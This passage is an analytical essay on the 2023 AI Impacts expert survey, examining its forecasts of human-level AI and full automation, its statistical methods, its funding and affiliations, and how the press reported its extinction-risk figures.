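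*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now reports the results, which its subtitle sums up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but it had fewer respondents than the 2023 edition, which the same web page lists at 2,778, and the UCL survey, which had 4,260 in the same year. The sample still gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points on any question that everyone answered. The summary on the group's website gives no figure for extinction, so the word "unsafe" doesn't show that the 5 percent median has risen.

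Two surveys from 2026 address the same subject with different respondents or different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of its 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 155 listed governance failure among their areas of expertise. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The study therefore includes many of the policy specialists whom ESPAI's choice of venues tends to miss. But specialists in AI risk don't represent AI researchers in general, so a high estimate from them would not confirm ESPAI's median.

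The other is a survey of AI researchers, reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a view about policy and, like a top worry, can't be converted into a probability. One researcher might want to slow down because of job losses but think extinction absurd, while another might put the risk at 10 percent and still oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

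## What forecasts of distant dates can mean

The best evidence for distrusting the survey's dates is in its own results. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of outperforming them at every job only by 2116. The forecast for tasks also depended on how the team asked the question. The date was 17 years away when respondents had to name a year, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability.

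### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In each of these editions, respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do all the tasks in any job, such as a surgeon's. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living.

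| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know the cause but mention several possibilities. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had to give dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

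The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the raw answers that Adamczewski lists, respondents asked for probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7 percent within 20 years, and FAOL 12.3 percent. If the missing instruction caused the whole difference, they would have to believe that war or some other disaster had about a 65 percent chance of stopping automation that would otherwise have arrived within those 20 years, and few people are that pessimistic.

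The warm-up questions are a better candidate explanation, because anyone who has just thought of the last job to be automated has the hardest case in mind. But they can't easily explain the answers about AI researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median chance of 5 percent that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. For HLMI, which includes AI research, the median over the same ten years was 10 percent. Respondents thus gave AI research a lower chance than a milestone that includes it, even though the question about AI researchers didn't mention the last job.

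People may give later dates whenever a question concerns a job, even though the team told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. The word "surgeon" brings to mind licences, lawsuits and frightened patients, while "task" may sound more like a benchmark.

The team could narrow down the cause of the gap by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the warm-up and with the instruction about disruption. Any gap that remained would have to come from the definitions.

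### One respondent, two formats

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, is asked about HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities format, she estimates in how many years HLMI will have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and answers 5, 20 and 50. In the fixed-years format, she estimates how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, and answers 10, 30 and 50 percent.

Lena is invented, but her numbers are the median answers in the two formats. They describe two quite different forecasts.

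| Chance of HLMI | Lena, asked for years | Lena, asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| Within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| Within 40 years | about 77% | 50% |

The 23 and 77 percent come from drawing straight lines between her answers. No real respondent saw both formats, so nobody could notice the conflict. Because the team assigned the formats at random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions.

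The 50 percent date is 2057 in the fixed-years format and 2040 in the other, and the published date of 2047 combines the two. This 17-year difference is larger than the effects of respondents' backgrounds that Grace and colleagues report. Respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, while citations and time in the field made no significant difference. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

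The effect also doesn't depend on how strange HLMI is. Adamczewski finds it for retail sales, a familiar job. The median respondent asked for a probability gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing that job by 2043. Among those asked for a year, about 85 percent expected machines to reach that 50 percent chance by 2043.

Part of the cause may be that some respondents misread the question. Grace and colleagues removed answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Some of these people had apparently divided 100 percent among the three periods. The check could miss anyone who did this with rising numbers, such as 20, 30 and 50. That person would mean that HLMI is certain within 40 years, but the team would record a 50 percent chance. Such mistakes make the fixed-years forecasts later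 than respondents intended, though nobody knows how many remain in the data.

The years offered could also affect the answers. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that those years cover the sensible range and spread her probabilities across them.

### From three answers to a curve

To combine the formats, the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise toward 100 percent. For each respondent, it chose the curve F with the smallest total squared error,

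(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each p is a probability and each t the number of years that goes with it. It then averaged the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

average(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

Marc Krüger, a reader of Grace's forum announcement, asked how the team could include researchers who think HLMI is impossible, since one infinite date makes the average date infinite. The team averages the probabilities for each year instead of dates. Someone who answers "never" contributes a probability close to zero in every year, which lowers the average curve slightly.

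Very few people answered "never". The team recorded that answer as 100 million years, so even one would greatly raise the mean. For a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the mean is 1,310 years. A single "never" among the roughly 850 people asked in this format would have raised it above 100,000, so apparently nobody gave one. For FAOL the mean is 784,000 years, which suggests that just under 1 percent answered "never". Outright disbelief was very rare among those who answered, though Thomas Dietterich is right that not every AI researcher takes HLMI for granted.

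### How much the statistics matter

In the same thread, Joshua Blake distrusted the team's assumption about the shape of the curves and asked for a check. Adamczewski's later report provides that check. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey, announced the report on the AI Impacts blog in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. His post only introduces Adamczewski's reanalysis, though it is sometimes mistaken for a second one.

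A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. He considers more than 15 percent of the fits extremely poor. But when he instead used flexible curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

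The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2080 at 0, 0, 5, 95 and 100 percent. The mean is 40 percent, which none of them would accept, and the median is 5 percent. The real answers on FAOL are almost this polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds large clusters near zero and near 100 percent.

He prefers the median, though he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also combines the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, because he regards the two as versions of one question.

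| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method puts the 50 percent date for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published date. The average does not reach 80 percent until 2843 because a sizeable minority of respondents give FAOL little chance even in the distant future. The median does not depend on how low their estimates are.

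Adamczewski merges the questions because people will quote a single date whatever the team does. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Of those, six gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier, and none gave only the FAOL date.

That is a real problem, but 2073 is an awkward solution. If either the wording about jobs or the wording about tasks misled people, half of the weight in the combined forecast goes to a misunderstanding. The combined date is also useful to people who argue that AI is further off. A forum post titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes the report at length and offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner.

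### Quoting ranges and both questions

In January 2024, Blake advised against quoting HLMI or FAOL alone. He recommended giving intervals instead of medians and saying plainly that the source is an expert survey that may be biased. He thinks the wording will otherwise let people pick whichever date suits their argument.

With the original method, the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80 percent chance by 2110. For FAOL, the corresponding years are 2051 and 2843, so the two ranges overlap for almost sixty years. The definitions still conflict, but a reader who sees the ranges is less likely to think AI researchers have settled on a particular year.

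Even a range can hide how much individuals disagree. Adamczewski's combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1 percent and another quarter put it above 60 percent. He recommends showing this spread alongside the forecast.

Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Someone who started ten years ago and thinks the area has come a third of the way would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, and the last few areas could take much longer than the typical one.

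Blake's warning about bias applies to all of these numbers, since people who think AI is promising are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* accepts that this probably makes experts' predicted dates earlier. It rates AI predictions as less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, but still potentially fairly informative.

### Do such guesses carry any information?

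Some critics object to the survey as a whole. Case Western Reserve University reported that Émile Torres urged people not to panic over the results. Dietterich's complaint in Scientific American that most respondents do no careful risk analysis also applies to the dates they forecast.

The record of AI forecasting gives them some support. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another, looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed, and most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

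Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column on how each person reached a prediction, which had "expert authority" as one option. As a result, some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 27 percent of those by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent of those by futurists.

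The correction removes a reason to think experts know no more than anyone else, but the experts still contradicted one another, and the popularity of dates about twenty years away is still suspicious. The 2023 survey's forecast of 24 years until HLMI falls within the familiar range of 15 to 25. But the forecast was 45 years in the 2016 survey and 38 in the 2022 survey, so respondents have not been repeating "about twenty years" each time.

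The careful analysis that Dietterich wants has not produced agreement on dates either. Grace and colleagues list forecasts from explicit models of AI progress, with median years from 2052 to beyond 3000, a wider spread than the survey's own question formats produce. Explicit models do have a clear advantage, because their assumptions are written down and a critic can identify the ones she rejects, whereas a survey respondent who types "20" gives no reasoning to check.

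Even people who dismiss such estimates as guesses tend to give them. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent and says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls any figure a wild guess, but ranks the risk well below that of a nuclear holocaust.

### Opinion and the future

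Grace points out that the survey shows many researchers are worried, which is true however poorly they forecast. The dates are less useful, even as a record of opinion, because a researcher who would say 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other may have no definite date in mind until asked. Adamczewski mentions the purist's conclusion that expert opinion on the subject is "undefined or unstable".

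Her point that governments have to guess anyway supports relying on the survey only if the answers are informative about the future. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and lists this first among the survey's limitations. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be very wrong. She leaves open whether the group predicts better than its individual members.

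Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can be surprisingly good. When people guess the weight of an ox, some go too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancel. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, however. The two formats give 2040 and 2057 for the same event, so at least one of them contains a shared error, and inviting another 20,000 researchers would not correct it.

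Comparisons over time are less affected, because each edition used the same formats. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved earlier even among respondents who were all asked to name years, and a shift that large would occur by chance only about once in ten thousand times. This is good evidence that researchers changed their minds, even if the dates themselves are unreliable.

This uncertainty is hard for policymakers to plan around. A child born in 2023 will be 24 in 2047 and 93 in 2116, so a school system that prepares her for only one of these dates relies heavily on how a survey question was worded.

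### What has happened since

Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts showed that AI has progressed faster than most people expected, including AI experts. 80,000 Hours also considers the survey's past estimates too pessimistic about what AI could do, citing simple Python coding as an example.

In the most striking case, respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2050, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. AI had solved several such problems by late 2026, so the forecast was decades too late on a question close to the respondents' own work.

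Blake pointed out that the survey's task forecasts can hardly be shown to be too early. A task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year by trying. If AI does a task before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late, but if the date passes and AI hasn't done the task, it may be that no laboratory tried. A list of the survey's known errors will therefore make respondents look too cautious, even if some of their other dates were too early. Todd's scoring avoids much of this problem because it includes benchmark scores and company revenues, which can fall short of a forecast as well as exceed it.

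Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also little evidence of who is right about distant dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the year's forecasts as others. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree by decades about HLMI if one of them thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things.

None of this shows how to correct the risk answers. The long-run impact question assumes HLMI and sets no date, so a respondent can be wrong about the timing by decades and still be right about the danger. Earlier arrival would leave less time for safety research and regulation, so someone who answered 5 percent when she expected HLMI in 2047 might give a higher figure if she now expected it in 2030. She might also give a lower figure if the systems built since she answered have behaved better than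 she feared.

The errors about mathematics make the 5 percent a weaker estimate of the risk itself. Researchers misjudged which abilities were close, even though this was the part of the future they knew best, so their risk estimates could easily be too high or too low.

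## Funding and affiliations

In August 2023, two months before the survey began, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded AI Impacts $345,000 to run it. Critics have concluded from connections like this one that the funders wanted an alarming result, that the researchers' own convictions determined which questions they asked, and that familiar names on the invitation attracted people who already agreed with them. Critics often make these charges together, but any one of them could be true without the others.

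### Who paid

In the journal article, Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American named a third backer of AI Impacts, Effective Altruism Funds. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, Effective Altruism Funds had given the group $75,000 by July 2022, more than a year before the survey, which may be why the journal article doesn't mention it. The entry also lists $250,000 from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

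The funders list the larger sums on their websites. Good Ventures records the survey grant in *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the others are in the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Open Philanthropy (three grants) | $182,000 | General support |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $303,000 | General support |
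| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn, through the same fund | $546,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | The survey |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 over two years | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, through the same fund | $341,000 | General support |
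| 2026 | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, through the same fund | $351,000 | General support |

The grants up to the end of 2023 total about $2.7 million, and the survey grant is 13 percent of that. The fund's figures are for recommended grants, a few of which may never have been paid.

All of these backers care about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to AI Impacts under "potential risks from advanced AI". The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications from organisations concerned with the "long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". Independent assessors recommend grants, and donors such as Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fund them. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

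### Ties to MIRI and to effective altruism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organisations to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names MIRI as the "receiving charity" for every grant to AI Impacts it has listed since 2021. Small projects often have a larger charity handle their money in this way. The arrangement doesn't show that MIRI directs the research, but the tie is closer than readers of the journal article would guess, because the funding statement doesn't mention MIRI.

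Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to a later version of the EA Forum entry. Christiano was therefore defending the work of a group he had helped create when he argued on the forum that non-response bias was probably modest, though his arithmetic is easy to check.

In their acknowledgments, Grace and colleagues thank 48 people by name for help with the research. The list includes Tallinn, who gave money through one of the two funders, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive of the other. It also includes Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute and had cited the 2022 edition in Time. Some others, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver and the political scientist Josh Kalla, come from outside these circles. None of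 the four critics in Scientific American is on the list.

The acknowledgments name people without describing what they did. Tallinn may have commented on a draft of the questionnaire, or only suggested a journalist to contact. Many medical journals require authors to declare whether a funder had any part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The survey's funding statement is a single sentence with names and addresses. The team could easily have declared the funders' role, and doing so matters more when people from both funders helped.

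### Whether the funders wanted a particular result

Nobody quoted in Scientific American makes this charge outright. Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda for the AI industry" and for its regulation, and she predicted a backlash. The magazine also reported that some unnamed researchers suspected the movement of influencing how the team framed the questions on existential risk.

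In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace describes the stronger version of this criticism, which is that a team might want results that support its funders' views and subtly adjust the survey to get them. She agrees that funding is a reasonable concern in general, but thinks it is unlikely to matter here.

Her first reason is that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little need to please anyone. The grants partly support this. AI Impacts had several donors, and most of the money was general support not tied to any one project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also doesn't require its assessors to agree. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) says that its method favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about. But the donors share an outlook, so a group that lost one of them by seeming to play down the risk might lose the others too.

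Her second reason is that "a lot of the funding" for the survey went to the respondents. She finds it odd to imagine a team spending $100,000 to reduce non-response bias and then feeling obliged to bring the bias back. If all 2,778 respondents had taken the full $50, the payments would have come to about $139,000, or 40 percent of the survey grant. Her description is therefore fair, although most of the grant must have gone to other things. She concedes that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also pay its respondents, but says her team did not make its decisions that way, a claim outsiders cannot verify.

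The published results are better evidence than either argument. In 2023 the team added a question about which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35 percent chose slower progress and 39 percent chose faster progress, which is not the result a backer of the pause letter would have wanted. The team also reported that the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes had fallen since 2022, and that most respondents attributed public concern about AI largely to misunderstandings. A team bending its results to suit donors would have had good reason to leave these questions out.

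Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the survey grant in March 2024, two months after the results came out, and its page doesn't give the original figure. The most likely reason for the change is that the final cost was hard to predict in August 2023, since the team decided to pay everyone only after the pilot that October. Still, changing a grant after seeing the results invites suspicion, which a sentence of explanation on the page would have prevented.

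Shared donors prove little. Tallinn also gave $38,000 to the organisers of the AIES conference in 2022 and $75,000 to FAccT in 2024, the two ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell wanted the survey to include. Few people would conclude from these donations that the conferences' papers exaggerate the risk of extinction.

### Whether convictions shaped the questions

A funder can influence a survey without pressuring anyone, by choosing a group that already wants to ask the questions the funder cares about. This is a more plausible route for influence than biased analysis, and it is closer to what the critics say. Examples are Thomas Dietterich's complaint about the "AI-doomer" perspective of many questions and Weiss-Blatt's remark about the agenda.

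Grace told Scientific American that if the criticism is "that we are EAs, it's probably hard to head off", and joked that she could denounce effective altruism. In response to concerns about bias on the topic, she said she had written one of the best pieces on counterarguments to the view that AI will cause human extinction. She also said that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about existential risk, and that their beliefs are "more all over the place than people think".

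The essay is good evidence that Grace, the survey's lead author, knows the opposing case well and is willing to publish it. It is weaker evidence about the questionnaire, which includes none of those arguments. Putting short counterarguments in the questionnaire beside Stuart Russell's warning and the argument for much faster technological progress would have answered Dietterich better than an essay that few respondents will have seen.

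Her point about her colleagues is hard to assess because nobody outside the group knows their views. A team with mixed views can also write a one-sided questionnaire if its members agree on which subject is important. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent may both think it the most interesting thing to ask about.

Grace and colleagues list economic inequality, bias, interpretability, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons among the subjects they covered, and a large part of the survey is only about dates. The charge therefore holds for the balance within the questions on risk, where respondents gave numerical probabilities only for extinction and its near equivalents, but not for the survey as a whole.

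### Whether familiar names attracted sympathetic researchers

The 2023 invitation listed some of the team's names and three affiliations (Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts). This could have made researchers who admired the team more likely to respond and those who distrusted it less likely.

In 2022, Grace tested invitations with different logos and listed affiliations, using various combinations of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, or none of them. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8 to 9 percent, about half of what the survey reaches after several reminders. Response rates varied more with the listed affiliations, but not in a pattern that made sense. Invitations listing Oxford alone did especially well, while those listing Oxford and its institute did especially badly, which Grace attributes to noise.

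She acknowledges that the trial "was not a careful scientific experiment", because her aim was to raise the response rate. She sent tiny successive batches, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and concentrated on whichever versions looked promising. She claims only that she would probably have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably increased participation.

Supporting even that modest claim would require a large effect. To reliably detect a rise from 8 to 10 percent, she would have needed about 6,400 people, split into two equal groups, but the 2022 edition invited only 4,271.

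The main problem is that a response rate does not show who replied, and a bigger sample would not fix this. Suppose that half of the invitees are worried about AI and that 8.5 percent of each half reply to a plain invitation. With a MIRI logo, the rate might rise to 10.2 percent among the worried and fall to 6.8 percent among the rest. The overall rate would still be 8.5 percent, so Grace would have seen no difference between the logos, but 60 percent of the respondents would now be worried instead of 50. The FAQ does not compare the answers that people gave after receiving each version, which is the comparison that matters.

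Other evidence suggests that recognition had little effect. In the 2024 edition, four people mentioned Grace in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. She also argues that researchers who studied in the United States should recognise the team more often than those who studied in Europe or Asia, but the median answer to the extinction questions was at least 5 percent in all three groups. The highest median, 10 percent, came from people who studied in Asia, where the team, a small group in Berkeley, is presumably least known. If recognition explained the result, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

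The team could settle the matter with little effort in a future edition. A co-author at Bonn could sign a randomly chosen half of the invitations, and Grace could sign the other half. The Bonn group would see no mention of AI Impacts before the questions began. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups' answers would then be due to the names.

### What the safeguards can catch

The team preregistered the survey, which makes it harder to try out many analyses and report the most striking one, provided that somebody compares the plan with the article. It also published its data, so anyone can recalculate every median. Adamczewski reran the original method and got dates close to the published ones, but AI Impacts published his report, so this was not a fully independent check. Together, preregistration and open data make it very unlikely that the team altered its numbers to suit a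 funder.

Preregistration and open data cannot correct a one-sided choice of topics. A team can preregister a one-sided questionnaire, and nobody can reanalyse answers to questions the team never asked. The team did publish the full questionnaire, so critics can see what it covers and point to gaps.

The ethics committee at Bonn approved the project. Such committees mainly review how researchers treat participants and their data, so its approval is weak evidence that the questions are fair to both sides of a debate.

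Virginia Dignum, a professor known for her work on responsible AI, was the article's associate editor at JAIR, so it was not vetted only by people who worry chiefly about extinction. But the article appeared in October 2025, two years after respondents had answered and 21 months after the headlines, so reviewers could ask for caveats about any slanted question but could not have it changed. They also missed two appendix tables that seem to contradict each other.

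Grace argues in the FAQ that the method had "essentially been peer reviewed" much earlier, because JAIR had published the nearly identical 2016 edition. This is reasonable for the date forecasts and the question about long-run impact, but not for the three extinction questions. Two of those date from 2022 and the third from 2023, and no journal had reviewed them when they made the news.

The best protection against a one-sided questionnaire is to write it with its critics. In what psychologists call adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on the design and on what each result would mean before anyone collects data. Grace and Dietterich could each write a question about the risks of AI, put each to a random half of the sample, and commit in advance to publishing both results together. Dietterich might ask which risks most need careful analysis, and Grace might keep her question about extinction.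 The team could also publish the drafts and say who commented on them and what changed as a result, so that readers could see whether a funder had influenced the wording.

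## How the results were announced, and the charge of distraction

Most people who heard of the survey got its results from a press release that AI Impacts issued on 4 January 2024, or from journalists who wrote about the results that week, rather than from the 48-page journal article. A few choices of wording therefore strongly affected what the public learned.

### The press release and the paper

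The headline of AI Impacts' press release gave a 5 percent chance of "human extinction" but left out the other half of the question, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The release also gave the mean answer, 16 percent, and compared it to Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death.

The 16 percent figure is the survey's mean answer to the broad version of the extinction question. AI Impacts could have picked a more alarming figure, the higher mean for the version about losing control. But the long-run impact question, which twice as many people answered, had a mean of 9 percent, or about one chamber in eleven. The median of 5 percent would be one in twenty. The comparison to Russian roulette also suggests that everyone dies, while the question includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

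AI Impacts was more careful in its blog summary of the results, where it wrote of "human extinction or similar", explained that the finding came from four questions, and quoted no mean estimates. The summary lists six findings, with the earlier dates for human-level AI first and extinction third. But even in the journal article, Grace and colleagues used shorthand, putting the three extinction questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, with no mention of disempowerment.

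In the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, Grace warns that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind. The warning is right, but her own group, which ran the survey, had made that simplification in its headline 21 months earlier, and journalists who left out disempowerment were following the group.

### How news reports misstated the figures

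Journalists introduced some of the mistakes themselves. In *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) quoted the question in full, including its mention of disempowerment, but called 5 percent the "mean prediction" for both the broad version and the one with a 100-year limit. Five percent was the median for both, and the means were about three times as high.

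The Independent reported in a video, *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, that 48 percent of participants gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. The 48 percent figure applies only to participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave a chance of at least 5 percent.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with a 5 percent chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. This combines two questions, whose medians were 5 percent for AI causing a catastrophe in any way and 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by loss of control. The article also reports that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, which would include an answer of 1 percent. They had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5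 percent chance.

Some coverage also dropped the words "at least". FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) has them in the headline, but the text says that almost 58 percent of respondents put the chance at 5 percent, when most of that group had given 10 percent or more. Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was more accurate. It attributed "5% or greater" to a majority and made clear that the estimate assumed AI smarter than humans.

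All of these numerical mistakes made the results look less alarming than they were. The exaggeration came from shortening the description of the outcome to "extinction", which AI Impacts had done itself.

"Half of the respondents gave at least 5 percent" is also easy to confuse with "5 percent of researchers expect extinction". If 5 researchers in a group of 100 are certain AI will wipe out humanity and the other 95 rule it out, then 5 percent of the group expect extinction, but the median answer is zero. If all 100 put the chance at 5 percent, the median is 5 percent, but nobody expects extinction, because each thinks humanity will probably survive.

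The survey found something closer to the second case, with much more disagreement. On the long-run impact question, only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more, so at most a tenth thought such outcomes more likely than not. The headline "researchers say there's a 5 percent chance" hides this spread because it sounds like a forecast the researchers agreed on.

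### Eleven other scenarios

Five of the survey's eleven risk scenarios worried more than 70 percent of the people who rated them. The ratings covered the next thirty years.

| Scenario | Share calling for substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
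| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

No scenario fell below 30 percent. Respondents could also add a scenario, but only 115 did. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, the one most like the disempowerment in the extinction questions came tenth. In that scenario, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals gain great power, and people have less say in decisions.

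The public has similar worries about misinformation. Grace and colleagues cite a poll of 2,068 registered American voters, about 80 percent of whom considered it an important concern. The public and the researchers agreed less about jobs. In the same poll, 68 percent were concerned about mass unemployment, while 47 percent of the researchers were as concerned about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. The researchers' scenario was more extreme, which may explain the gap.

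Headlines could have led with the finding that 86 percent of AI researchers see serious cause for concern about misinformation, but few did. News outlets did report results other than extinction risk. Gizmodo covered misinformation, authoritarian control, inequality and engineered viruses further down in its article. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) put the other risks in its headline, and The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* led with the disagreement among researchers.

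The 86 percent is a share of people and the 5 percent is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that misinformation is seventeen times as serious. But both are central results, and a press release that presented them together would have given a fairer picture of what worries AI researchers.

### The charge of distraction

Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague notions of human extinction "are being used as a smokescreen" to draw attention away from more urgent existing problems. The magazine named discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported a milder complaint from some people in the AI community, who think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues.

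Grace replied that the concerns "all add together" as a reason to be careful. The argument is plausible when one measure helps with several dangers. For example, a law requiring companies to test their systems and report accidents could catch both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps people make viruses. The argument is less convincing when measures compete for resources. If a regulator sends eight of its ten inspectors to look for signs of runaway AI, it has only two left for hiring tools.

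The charge of distraction is true only if stories about extinction take attention away from AI's present harms. They could instead displace stories about other subjects, such as football, or make people more interested in AI's problems in general. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps of this kind in the argument. One version of the argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and argue for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

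Van Erven's word "used" also implies that somebody intends the distraction. The survey would serve that purpose poorly, because it also gave journalists the figures on misinformation and inequality. But readers can be distracted without anyone intending it, so the claim that they were needs separate evidence.

### An experiment with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested how stories about existential risk affect readers. They mention the 5 percent median from an earlier edition of the survey as a fact frequently cited in such stories.

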